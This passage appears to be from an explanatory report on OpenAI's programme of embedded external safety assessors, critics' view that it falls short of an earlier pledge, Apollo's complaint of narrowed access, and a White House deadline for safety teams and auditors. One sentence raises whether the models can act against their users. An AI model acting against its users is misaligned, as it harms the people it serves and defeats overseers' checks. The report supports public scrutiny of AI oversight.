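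Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, though it and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Goodfire could still make the models safer that way, but it would be a less independent check on OpenAI.

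Apollo reported by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. The four-month project was announced in mid-November, so it is unlikely to finish before March 2027, and OpenAI may release new models before then. The assessors do not decide on releases, so their influence depends on what they report and whether the board acts on it.

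### The White House deadline

OpenAI said the embedded assessments were part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but noted that the company had not mentioned Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

On 3 December the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). OpenAI already has Safety Systems, so it may not have to change much to meet the first requirement. An auditor could add more by checking whether the company follows its own procedures, for example by looking up every unresolved alert and confirming that staff paused the run. The embedded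 assessors instead investigate subjects they have agreed with OpenAI. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
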